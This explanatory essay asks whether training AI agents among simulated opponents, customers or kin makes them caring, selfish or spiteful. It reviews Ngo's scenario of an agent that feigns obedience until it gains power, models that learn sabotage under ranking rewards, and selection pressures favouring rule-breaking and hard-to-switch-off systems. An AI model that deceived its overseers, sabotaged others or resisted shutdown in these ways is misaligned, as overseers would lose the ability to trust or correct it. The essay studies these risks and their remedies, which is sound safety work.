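# Simulated Other Agents in Single-Agent Training: Do They Select for Helping or Harming?

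## How a single agent is trained among simulated others

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts to score higher next time. Much of this training now involves simulated agents (some writers say virtual agents), which act in the training environment but are not trained there. For example, a system learning to handle complaints practises on a language model that plays the customer, and a system learning a board game plays against a program or an older version of itself. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether training with simulated agents leaves a system disposed to help others, harm them, or merely use them. The disagreement starts from how training treats the simulated agents, which is fairly simple to describe mathematically.

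### Agent, environment, reward, policy

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard setup, which divides the world into an agent and its environment. The agent makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else, including the agent's own body if it has one. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns the next observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, received a reward of 0 until the last step of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

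An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In a modern system, the weights of a neural network encode the policy. In the standard formulation given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the greatest expected sum of rewards. Training approaches that policy gradually. The developer runs the agent through the environment many times, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

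Reward and objective are easy to confuse. The reward is the number that training is designed to increase, and the objective is what the trained system pursues for its own sake. The training algorithm scores only behavior, so it has no access to the objective. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by an occasional human inspection. The robot might come to want clean kitchens, satisfied inspectors, or something else that happened to occur alongside both.

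Other people are part of the agent's environment. Silver and colleagues expect their kitchen robot to learn to encourage young children to make less mess, and they describe a squirrel that, to avoid hunger, bluffs about where it has hidden its nuts. Both social skills help the agent earn a reward defined without reference to anyone else, and neither requires the agent to care how the child or the rival squirrel fares.

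### Kinds of simulated agent

The simplest simulated agent is a scripted character, which follows rules that a designer writes by hand. For example, a shopkeeper in a game might raise prices for anyone who steals. Another kind is a fixed program that computes its behaviour instead of following a list, such as a chess engine or a previously trained, frozen neural network. It can cope with situations its maker never thought of, but it does not change while the learner trains.

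In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner. The developer may save a snapshot of the learner, train the learner against it, and swap in a newer snapshot once the learner has surpassed the old one. Self-play is attractive because it keeps the opponent at about the right difficulty.

Language models that play users are the newest kind of simulated agent, and perhaps the most important commercially. Developers usually ask an off-the-shelf assistant to play the customer, but assistants are too helpful to be realistic customers. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *MIMESIS*, work done largely at Meta. On τ-bench, a test of agents that serve users with the help of software tools, one fixed agent succeeded in 63.6% of its interactions with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the people. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a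 simulator on human conversations and taught it 13 awkward habits of real users, such as hiding the criteria by which they judge an answer, changing their demands, and declining to clarify. They then froze the simulator and trained an agent in conversation with it, so only the agent's weights changed. Across eight environments, the resulting agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and this held for all nine simulated users reserved for testing. The comparison measured how well the agents did their tasks, not how they are disposed towards the people they serve.

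Other projects use the same approach. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a set of training environments in which an agent must clarify simulated users' intentions, plan their trips or, in some cases, change their minds. The source of the reward also varies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a small assistant in two ways, one with rewards from the simulated user and the other with rewards from an outside judge model.

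### Folding the others into the environment

Suppose the environment is in state s. The learner takes action a and the other agent takes action b. Write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that the next state is s′, and q(b | s) for the probability that the other agent, following its policy q, takes action b in state s. The learner does not choose b, so all it ever meets is an average over the things the other agent might do:

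P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The reward averages in the same way. The other agent is now part of the world, which now has somewhat more complicated rules of motion. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the general result that, as long as the policies of all the other agents stay fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The best policy for that problem is exactly the best response to those agents.

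In a made-up example, a simulated robot earns one point for getting a crate through a doorway where a scripted worker is standing. The worker steps aside with probability 0.7. If the robot drives forward, it always gets through when the worker has moved, and gets through with probability 0.2 when the worker has not, by knocking the worker down. Then P′(through | doorway, drive) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, so a sticky door that gave way 76% of the time would train the robot in the same way.

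The worker's injuries can affect the robot's training in only two ways. The first is through the reward, where the designer can subtract points for injuries or add the welfare of others to the score. *Be Considerate* (2021) does the latter, using "caring" coefficients to set how heavily effects on others weigh against the agent's own reward, from selfish to selfless. The second is through the worker's later behaviour. A worker who remembers the collision and blocks the doorway for the rest of the day lowers the robot's score. The robot will learn to avoid collisions that have this consequence, but training won't discourage collisions that nobody remembers or punishes.

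Even so, the robot won't necessarily become callous. When it gets the same reward whether or not it acts callously, training pushes in neither direction, and its behavior depends on what was in the network beforehand and on how habits from other situations carry over. These influences may be large for a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

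If the other agent has a memory or a mood, Garrido-Merchán's result still holds, but that memory or mood becomes part of the state and may be hidden from the learner. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) similarly treats the partners' entire policies as the hidden variable. Training with many different partners therefore directly rewards a learner for quickly working out whether its current partner is patient, forgetful or gullible, a social ability that is equally useful for helping the partner and for swindling it.

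### When the others learn too

In multi-agent training, several systems learn at once and adapt to one another, so the policy q changes from one update to the next, and P′ changes with it. Garrido-Merchán notes that simultaneous learning always violates the condition for treating the other agents as part of the environment, and that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, therefore loses its usual guarantee of convergence.

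The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course, uses an example to show how fixed and learning partners differ. Two friends choose separately between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Going together is worth 2 to the one who gets their favourite composer and 1 to the other, and going apart is worth nothing to either. If the friend has fixed habits, the Stravinsky lover can only adapt, and should choose Bach if the friend does so more than two times in three. If the friend is still learning, the Stravinsky lover can keep choosing Stravinsky so that the friend learns that going to Bach alone is worth nothing. This is opponent shaping, a best response to the way the other learns. It isn't possible in single-agent training, because a simulated agent follows a fixed policy and retaliates, forgives or bears a grudge only if that policy already provides for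 it.

Some self-play falls on the multi-agent side of this line. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single language model play every participant in a conversation, such as a car's buyer and seller who wanted incompatible prices. A judge model scored each participant on several criteria, including whether it reached its goal and how the relationship was affected. The model learned from all the roles together, so every update changed both sides of the conversation. An opponent that is a frozen snapshot, by contrast, can be folded exactly into the environment until the developer replaces it. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) deliberately fixes a mixture of opponents' policies, folds it into the environment, and solves the resulting single-agent problem.

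### Where the question came from

The worry began with multi-agent training. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) worried that powerful AI systems might fall into destructive conflict, extort one another, or get stuck in social dilemmas, games in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each player may have reason not to. Clifton called it "as yet unclear" how training many agents together would affect the cooperativeness of advanced systems, and asked, among other things, whether it would produce the human habit of punishing unfairness even when this leaves the punisher worse off.

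Later that year, Ngo (2020) argued in *Multi-agent safety* that agents trained among competitors might acquire dangerous core motivations that later training would not remove. Ngo added that many of the arguments apply more broadly, since challenges from a complex environment could play the role of other agents when a single agent is trained. A few months later, Ngo (2021) listed eight claims in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, without endorsing all of them. They included the claims that multi-agent training is one of the most dangerous ways to build a generally intelligent system and that it makes important new safety techniques possible.

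The folding formula partly supports Ngo's remark. To the learner, a fixed rival is part of the environment, so a single agent among simulated rivals can face much the same pressures as one among real rivals. But fixed rivals don't produce escalation, in which each side improves in response to the other, and Ngo's account of how sophisticated abilities arise relies heavily on escalation. Self-play with regularly updated snapshots restores much of it.

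### Four outcomes that look alike

An agent may treat simulated others well in training for different reasons. It may care, valuing their welfare for its own sake. It may cooperate instrumentally, helping because that increases its own reward. It may be indifferent, helping or harming only as a by-product of pursuing something else. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is indifferent to whether it vacuums up the cat, because its designer forgot to mention the cat. Or the agent may be spiteful, and behave well only because acting on its spite would have reduced its reward too much. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate the preferences of others. This includes vengefulness and hostility to a particular group,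 but not punishing a cheat purely to deter cheating.

A little algebra shows how much these overlap. Let r be the agent's reward, W the welfare of the other agent, and suppose the agent pursues r + αW. Care means that α is positive, and spite that it is negative. Instrumental cooperation and indifference both have α = 0: they are the same objective in circumstances where helping does and does not pay. (Real dispositions are messier. A vengeful agent has a negative α only towards those who have wronged it.)

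If this agent deals with a simulated customer, and good service brings r = 1 and W = 1 while neglect brings 0 for both, it will serve the customer whenever 1 + α > 0. An agent that does so may be caring, purely self-interested or mildly spiteful. In a zero-sum game, where a win brings r = 1 and W = −1 and a loss the reverse, the agent will play to win whenever α < 1. An agent that cares a fair amount about its opponent therefore plays exactly like one that enjoys the opponent's defeat. Good service to customers or ruthlessness at chess is thus weak evidence of whether an agent is caring or spiteful.

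The dialogues that Jiang and colleagues collected are ambiguous in the same way. Their trained model scored higher than the untrained one on measures such as empathy and the search for compromise, which were not part of its reward. In one conversation, a character who wants fried chicken has a friend who is trying to eat healthily, and proposes fried chicken tonight and a salad bar tomorrow. The character might have made this offer out of consideration for the friend or simply to get fried chicken.

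Watching an agent for longer reveals little more about its objective, because wherever its conduct affects reward, training pushes that conduct towards whatever scores best, regardless of the objective. Only cases where helping and harming score the same are informative, and even there a kind act may just be a habit carried over from cases where kindness was rewarded. Some dispositions never show at all. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that settle into cooperation because each would punish a defector without mercy. Nobody defects, so nobody carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its harshness. They also consider it an open question what should count as strong evidence of spite, since there are good reasons to want AI systems that sometimes punish.

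Cecilia Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, adds two complications that particularly concern language models. A model may cooperate because it is not competent enough at pursuing a goal to do otherwise, and that cooperation could vanish as the model improves. A model that recognises an artificial test may also behave differently in it than elsewhere. Tilli proposes examining altruism, spite and similar properties one at a time, each across many different tasks, and distinguishing agents that follow a norm to avoid the consequences of breaking it from agents that follow it without any such calculation.

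## The view that simulated rivals teach an agent to harm

Some researchers fear that an agent trained among rivals will come to want to harm others, and not merely learn how. They reason partly from human evolution. The broad survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats it as plausible that evolution made people prone to vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders, and that competitive training could select for similar traits in machines. Macé and colleagues describe in detail how this might happen, focusing on spite because of its effect on conflicts between powerful AI systems.

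Suppose a fight would destroy 10 units of resources on each side. An agent that cares only about itself counts this as a loss of 10. An agent that counts half of the other side's losses as its own gain sees a loss of only 5, so it has less reason to settle peacefully. It also values winning more, because it values the loser's defeat. Macé and colleagues expect preferences like this to outlast most other features of an agent, since agents generally act to preserve their preferences.

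### Four routes to spite

Spite can arise as a commitment device, a trait that benefits its holder because others know about it. Suppose one agent proposes how to split ten coins, another accepts or refuses, and neither gets anything after a refusal. A responder who wants only coins will accept a single coin. A responder who also resents each coin the proposer keeps as much as losing half a coin of its own will refuse any offer below four. A proposer who knows this will offer four, so the spiteful responder ends up richer.

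This responder really would rather have nothing than accept three coins; it isn't faking spite to get a better deal. A process that selects agents by their coins will favour it because of that preference. Macé and colleagues take the idea from indirect evolutionary game theory, which models agents that pursue their own preferences while selection acts on those preferences according to how well the agents do. They see the same pressure in games like Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver is known to prefer a crash to humiliation, the other tends to swerve.

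Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward. If training keeps only the highest scorer in a group, an agent improves its chance of being kept by lowering the others' scores. An agent that simply wants to lower those scores will then behave successfully, whether or not the others know it wants this.

A system may instead acquire spite by imitating people. If human demonstrators often retaliate when it does them no good, a system trained to copy them will match them well by wanting to retaliate. Macé and colleagues cite a review of psychological research on revenge, which found that people choosing a punishment focus more on whether it fits the offence than on whether it will prevent another. In economic games, people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss.

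Language models sometimes behave as this route predicts. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) offered eight models a choice among four ways of allocating points to themselves and another model. In examples that the paper classes as "non-envious" reasoning, GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both chose 4 points for themselves and 2 for the other model over 5 and 7, giving up one point to deny the other model five. Llama 4 Maverick went further and imposed heavy penalties on its opponent at a cost to itself, while Mistral Small chose cooperatively throughout. This is weak evidence that the models learned spite from human writing. The prompt presented the exercise as a 100-point evaluation, so a model might have thought its job was to beat the other one. As Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge, the models also differ in their data and later training, either of which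 could explain why they behaved differently.

Lastly, spite may result from a system wrongly generalising what it learned in training. A system that learned to punish cheats because punishment deters them might go on to punish far more than deterrence requires. Training may also instil a simple desire to punish more easily than a habit of judging, case by case, how much punishment is useful. Macé and colleagues give religious doctrines of eternal torment as a human example that nobody could have predicted from evolutionary pressures alone.

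### When sabotage beats work

The direct-proxy route depends on how the designer turns results into reward. Suppose a simulated rival will have 4 points if left alone. The agent can either work, which earns it 3 points, or sabotage the rival, which earns it 1 point and takes away the rival's 4.

| Agent's action | Agent's points | Rival's points | If reward is points | If reward is for finishing ahead |
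|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 3 | 4 | 3 | Loss |
| Sabotage | 1 | 0 | 1 | Win |

Suppose an agent can work, which earns it 3 points and its simulated rival 4, or sabotage the rival, which leaves the agent with 1 point and the rival with 0. The agent learns to work if it is rewarded for its own points, but learns sabotage if it is rewarded for finishing ahead, even though sabotage cuts their combined total from 7 points to 1.

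The example puts more pressure on motives than an ordinary zero-sum game does. Suppose the agent values its own points plus α times the rival's. Working is then worth 3 + 4α and sabotage is worth 1, so the agent will choose sabotage only if α is below −½. An agent that is merely selfish, or that mildly dislikes its rival, works and loses. Training will keep changing such an agent until it chooses sabotage, and may do so by strengthening its dislike of the rival. A zero-sum game does not select against mild sympathy, because an agent with mild sympathy already plays to win.

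Zero-sum games carry a different danger. An agent that wants only to lower its opponent's score will play them as well as one that wants to raise its own, so training only on zero-sum games does not penalise spite. Adding a single solitary puzzle would, because a purely spiteful agent has no reason to solve a puzzle with no opponent. Similarly, Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it a priori plausible that spite is more likely to arise in systems trained only on zero-sum games. It proposes comparing these systems with ones also trained on cooperative or mixed games.

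Motives other than spite can also lead to sabotage. An agent that wants the reward itself will sabotage rivals to get it, and will stop once its rank no longer affects the reward. An agent that wants to finish ahead for its own sake is closer to being spiteful, because it values a rival's low score as part of its own success. Agents with any of these three motives earn the same reward in the example, so training with ranking could produce spite, but the argument doesn't establish how often it will.

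Ranking players can reward harm even when the rules seem designed to study cooperation. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players occasionally get the chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, secretly and without losing any themselves. A player who wants a high rank always has a reason to do this, and would even give up a few points for the chance, while a player rewarded in proportion to its points has no reason to.

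The incentive to harm rivals weakens as the field grows, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be the agent's main obstacle. Suppose the agent in the sabotage example faces ten rivals, one with 4 points and nine with 2, and can sabotage only the leader. Working lets it beat the other nine, while sabotage lets it beat only the leader. With only two players, however, ranking makes the contest completely zero-sum. Much the same happens in a large field if only two players have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is minor in simple tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt others without losing much oneself, and larger in complex games.

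Direct evidence is scarce. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, it remains largely unknown whether relative rewards make agents more prone to conflict than absolute rewards do. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports more misaligned behaviour in nine of ten cases after training for competitive success, but its models competed for the approval of simulated audiences.

### Rivals that do not learn

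In single-agent training the rivals follow fixed policies, which matters more for some routes than for others. It doesn't affect the direct proxy. The rival in the sabotage example could be a script that collects 4 points unless someone interferes, and a reward for finishing ahead would still favour sabotage, because the rival doesn't have to notice the damage or learn from it.

But it is less clear that an agent would learn spite from a script this simple. Spite is a desire to frustrate preferences, and a counter that goes up to 4 doesn't have any, so the agent might learn only to push down a certain number. Macé and colleagues expect motives about other agents' preferences to be more likely where those preferences are easier to observe. If so, training is more likely to produce spite when a language model plays a rival that says what it hopes for and protests when it loses. Macé and colleagues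 would lose some confidence in their approach if it turned out that networks never form motives about whether others get what they want, even after long training in games that mix cooperation and competition.

The commitment device needs much more from the simulated rival, which must perceive the agent's character and give way because of it. In models of indirect evolutionary game theory, selection doesn't favour preferences about others when nobody can observe them. An agent therefore gains nothing from being fearsome when a scripted rival never yields. But some fixed rivals do yield. A language model playing a supplier may lower its price when the agent threatens it, and training will then reinforce threats. The supplier still sees only what the agent says and does, so an agent that bluffs well earns as much as one that is truly vindictive. The commitment device is therefore a weak route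 to vindictiveness in single-agent training unless the simulated rivals are good at telling bluffs from real vindictiveness.

The other two routes don't require rivals that learn. A system can pick up human vindictiveness from text or demonstrations without meeting a rival in training, and anything it learns about harming rivals, even scripted ones, may generalise too widely.

### Zero-sum games as lessons in reasoning

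These arguments matter mainly because researchers now use zero-sum games to teach language models to reason, not only to train board-game programs. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. The winner received +1 and the loser −1. With this training, the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no such problems. Liu and colleagues found that habits such as working through cases one by one carried over from the games to mathematics.

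Zero-sum games suit this purpose well because the rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge the answers, and the supply of games is unlimited. Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against a frozen commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The learner's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. They attribute the smaller improvement to the learner finding weaknesses in Gemini that it could exploit.

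*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 26 new games written by language models, and expanded these and the three from SPIRAL into 336 variants. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned from records of a larger model playing these games against itself, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. The smaller model imitates a competitor before competing itself, so the imitation route and the direct-proxy route could both operate.

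Each training update treats the opponent's moves as part of the environment, although the opponent is a copy of the learner. The copy still responds within each game, so a threat that makes it back down would earn reward. Cooperation can never earn reward. Li and colleagues point out that the average result across both seats is always zero, so the two copies cannot both gain. This holds even for the negotiation games, which end with a winner and a loser or in a draw, although real negotiators can often both gain by trading things they value differently.

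A pessimist can reasonably see this as the kind of training most likely to produce spite. The reported gains don't show whether it does, because they concern reasoning and skill at games, and a spiteful model could score as well on a mathematics test as a considerate one. Liu and colleagues also trained for only 400 steps of 128 samples each, or 51,200 in all, on a model that had already learned from an enormous body of text. If spite needs a long period of reinforcement, these experiments may have been too short to produce it, but later ones may be long enough.

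### Motives that are useful almost everywhere

Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* extends the worry to agents that bear nobody any ill will. Ngo imagines agents competing for virtual food. They are rewarded only for food, but getting more of it may require them to communicate, form coalitions or work out the physics of their world. Ngo expects much of their interesting behaviour to come from these pressures rather than directly from the reward, and the motives most likely to become central to be those that helped in almost every situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions.

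Ngo then imagines that developers briefly train such an agent further for a real job, such as running a company, in which they don't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent would look like a good chief executive whether it lost its desire for resources or kept the desire and realised that the best way to satisfy it is to act obediently until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one additional inference, whereas the first requires removing a goal that earlier training reinforced for a very long time.

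Ngo's argument is about how agents get their goals, unlike the familiar claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources, which is about agents that already have goals. Rivals aren't essential to Ngo's argument, but they change what gathering resources involves. An agent alone in its world only has to collect food, while an agent with rivals may have to take food from them or keep them from getting it.

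An agent that wants resources, unlike a spiteful one, will leave others alone when they have nothing it wants. Not all the motives on Ngo's list are hostile, since an agent that builds coalitions has to give others a reason to join. The argument also assumes that an agent spends a long formative period among competitors and is then briefly trained for a job. Current language models go through something closer to the reverse, with a long period of predicting human text before they play any games.

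As a remedy, Ngo proposes that humans give instructions inside the simulated world throughout the formative period, with large rewards for following them. One commenter objected that an agent that already wanted resources could learn to follow instructions as a way of getting them, just like the chief executive. Ngo conceded that this was a concern but hoped it would matter a lot whether instruction training started 20% or 99% of the way through the agent's training. Designers could also choose instructions that conflict with the agent's existing motives, which is much harder to do when training a chief executive.

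### Selection between systems

AI systems continue to compete after training ends. Developers, customers and regulators decide which systems to copy, use or ban, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* compares these decisions to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds multiply faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions, since companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that sell badly.

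The worry is that this process favours selfish systems. An agent willing to break rules when nobody is looking has all the options of a scrupulous agent and some others, so it will often get better results. A system that only seems useful may spread as quickly as one that is, and a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that isn't. None of this requires malice in the agent or its maker. It could happen even if every simulated agent in training were friendly, because careful developers might lose customers to careless ones.

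This argument about harm is broad, but it predicts selfishness, not spite. The outcome also depends on what the people selecting the systems reward and which systems they start with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Under the same selection process, groups of Claude models kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 models started at around 70% and fell, and among Gemini models it was often below 60%.

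### Remedies and their costs

Macé and colleagues propose several changes to training. The most direct is to score agents by absolute instead of relative performance, which in the sabotage example makes work the better choice. When developers need a ranking, Oesterheld suggests dividing the competitors into two groups. Each competitor plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing by harming an opponent. However, each competitor then meets about half as many opponents, which makes the results less precise.

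The same principle explains why some relative scoring is harmless. In a common method of training language models, the developer has a model attempt the same problem several times and scores each attempt against the average. No attempt can interfere with another, so the training can't reward sabotage.

Macé and colleagues also propose replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities, except in safety methods that rely on competition, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. They would remove games like Chicken, filter spiteful examples out of the data that systems imitate, and search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise that behaviour. For reasoning, it is hard to estimate how much would be lost by replacing zero-sum games. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest cooperative games as a next step, but a cooperative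 game may not offer as simple and reliable a reward.

Designers could also add a prosocial term to the reward, so that the agent is rewarded for benefiting others. Suppose the agent in the sabotage example receives its own points minus the rival's. Work then scores 3 − 4 = −1 and sabotage scores 1 − 0 = 1. If the designer adds β times the rival's points, work scores −1 + 4β and sabotage still scores 1, so work wins only when β is greater than ½. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a more generous version for social dilemmas, in which each agent receives the sum of everyone's rewards. In a zero-sum game that sum is always zero, so the agent would learn nothing from it. Designers who want an agent to value others' rewards as much as its own therefore have to change the game as well.

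All these measures assume that developers can influence what a system wants even if they fail to align it. Macé and colleagues are not confident of this, which depends on how well early motives last. They also worry that the measures could backfire, because an agent that others see as less spiteful may get worse deals. In the coin-splitting example, removing the responder's spite cuts its share from four coins to one. They expect the effect to be small in practice, since other agents may not know how spiteful an AI system is, or may have committed to a course of action beforehand. They also think the measures will matter most for systems whose aims people don't share, and people have less reason to mind if those systems get bad deals.

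Piche and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that they ran with low reasoning effort, cooperated so readily that greedy agents could exploit it. They then trained other agents with a method called Advantage Alignment. In simplified form, it scores each action by A₁ + wA₂, where A₁ and A₂ measure how much better than expected the action turns out for the agent and for its partner. The weight w is positive when the agent has recently done well, which reinforces actions that help the partner, and negative when it has done badly, which reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The resulting agents cooperated, punished greedy players and resisted exploitation, so an agent can protect itself without being hostile from the start.

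This solution makes the other doubt Macé and colleagues raise more pressing, because a vengeful agent would also help those who treated it well and hurt those who didn't. One test is to let the agent punish someone when punishment cannot deter, such as in its last encounter with a partner whom nobody will meet again. A vengeful agent should punish, and an agent that punishes only to deter should not. But Macé and colleagues note that people might, in principle, want AI systems to commit to punishments in advance and carry them out even when they can no longer deter, since a threat works only if others expect the agent to follow through. An agent with that policy would punish in this test without being spiteful.

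Macé and colleagues suggest using alignment techniques to examine an agent's reasoning when it punishes. The severity of the punishment may also help show why the agent punishes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls vengefulness a crude way of sustaining cooperation and prefers punishments calibrated to avoid needless damage. If a fine of 3 points would make cheating unprofitable, an agent that regularly imposes 10 deserves suspicion, though it may have misjudged how much was needed.

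## The view that growing up among others teaches care

The hope that growing up among others teaches care draws partly on human evolution, as does the fear that rivals teach spite. People can be vicious towards outsiders, but they also love their children, stand by their friends and sometimes help strangers they will never meet again. Some researchers conclude that a mind may come to value other agents' desires for their own sake if it grows up among those agents, gains by dealing well with them and loses by crossing them. If they are right, training among simulated agents could make an AI system kinder, and a system trained only on solitary puzzles misses something important.

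### How reward could turn into care

Training and natural selection both act on results, so anyone who holds this view has to explain how they could produce a motive. Parents are the standard example. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, yet parents want their children to be well and rarely think about genes. Loving a child usually leads a parent to do what spreads the parent's genes, and it is faster and more reliable than calculating the genetic benefit of every sleepless night. A neural network might similarly learn to want a partner to do well, if that is easier to learn than estimating, case by case, how useful the partner's goodwill is.

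Care, like spite, may also benefit an agent because others can see it. Suppose an investor has 5 coins and can either keep them or entrust them to a partner, who makes them grow. The partner can then share the proceeds, which gives each of them 10, or run off with them, which gives the partner 15 and the investor nothing. A partner that values only its own coins will run off. A partner that values each of the investor's coins at α of its own will share if 10 + 10α > 15, that is, if α > ½. An investor who can tell the two apart will trust only the caring partner, which ends up with 10 coins while the selfish one gets none. A process that selects partners by their coins will then favour sincere care, even though the investor's coins play no part in the selection.

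Lasting relationships also reward skill at cheating. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue that such relationships make reciprocity possible, which gives individuals a reason to cheat, then to detect cheats, and then to evade detection. They suggest that this escalation could drive the growth of intelligence. It would make individuals better at cheating as well as at friendship.

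*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) formalizes this idea with a mathematical model of a population of copies of one agent, each of which must choose between completing its task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards the same choice for every copy, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations. If a share p of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth rate is, up to a constant, 0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. A population that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

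An agent that doesn't know these frequencies can learn them by counting past rewards. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards, and they prove that with enough experience the agent's choices converge to the tradeoffs that people reward. But the agents in the model have only frequencies of action and nothing corresponding to caring about anyone. Brennan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed or manipulated environment would socialize an agent towards bad conduct just as effectively.

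The human evidence is suggestive but limited, because it comes from a single species whose members lived among relatives, depended on one another for years and often showed their feelings on their faces without meaning to. Nate Soares, a critic of the view, replies that an AI system would more likely learn to use others than to care about them.

### Organic alignment

Softmax, founded in San Francisco by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, is the company most committed to this view. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines alignment between individuals as sharing fundamental goals. Alignment is "organic" when individuals who depend on one another also take on a common goal, the healthy development of the group. The main example is the body, in which liver cells and muscle cells do different work but both serve the organism, and together form a new individual. Softmax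 sees the same process in packs, families and nations, and wants to develop a mathematical theory of it that would help align people with AI systems.

Softmax contrasts organic alignment with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. Such a system goes wrong when the person or the rules are wrong, and Softmax thinks this becomes more likely as the system grows smarter than whatever controls it. Hierarchical alignment would then work best on weak systems, which need it least. An organically aligned agent keeps learning how to fit in with others, so it should get better at staying aligned as it becomes smarter.

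The analogy with the body gives this last claim little support. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, who also look to such evolutionary transitions for lessons about AI, observe that the units of a larger organism tend to become simpler over time. Simple units are easier to control, though they may be less useful than intelligent ones. Bodies also organise competition among their cells, which removes damaged cells and suppresses harmful mutations. A body therefore has some of the control that Softmax hopes to do without.

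Softmax studies how agents align in simple simulated worlds. *Metta AI*, an open-source project, describes one such world, a grid in which each agent sees only the squares around it. Agents collect diamonds, convert them to energy at charging stations, and spend the energy at a "heart altar" to earn reward. Every action costs energy. An agent can attack another, which freezes the victim for a while and lets the attacker steal its resources. Agents can also spend energy on a shield, share energy or resources, and leave markers to communicate.

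Whether an agent should help or attack depends partly on kinship. The designers can give each pair of agents a random kinship score, put agents in teams, or group them into larger clans and families. Agents share reward with their kin. In *Metta Learning*, Bloomin takes this idea from kin selection, the theory that evolution favours helping relatives because they carry many of the same genes. In the simplest version, an agent receives its own reward plus k times another agent's, where k is their kinship. If a gift of energy lowers the giver's own reward by 1 point and raises the receiver's by 3, giving increases the giver's total reward when 3k > 1. More generally, helping increases the helper's total reward when k times the receiver's gain exceeds the helper's loss. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, with genetic relatedness in place of k.

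The project's designers want agents to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers. They expect this variety to keep agents learning, because purely competitive games often settle into strategies that are hard to leave. They also plan to let agents choose mates and share future rewards with them, which would carry a penalty.

Reward sharing gives even a purely selfish agent a reason to help its kin, because their success is part of its own score. The same agent has good reason to freeze and rob a stranger with whom it shares no reward, if it can do so without being punished. The experiments would need to show whether an agent in such a world comes to love its kin, and whether that love would extend to people.

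### What Softmax has published

By late 2026, Softmax had published code, games and essays, but few measured results. Its paper *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a suite of games for testing how well agents work with others. In the spring of 2026, the benchmark's software package, *CoGames*, contained one game, Cogs vs Clips. A team of agents must gather resources and fend off a rogue swarm, and its members can communicate only by moving around and displaying symbols such as a heart. The team receives a collective score, and the benchmark can measure which agents raise their teams' scores by assigning them to teams at random. This is a sensible test of teamwork, but it can't detect care, because a collective score also rewards a selfish agent for being a good teammate.

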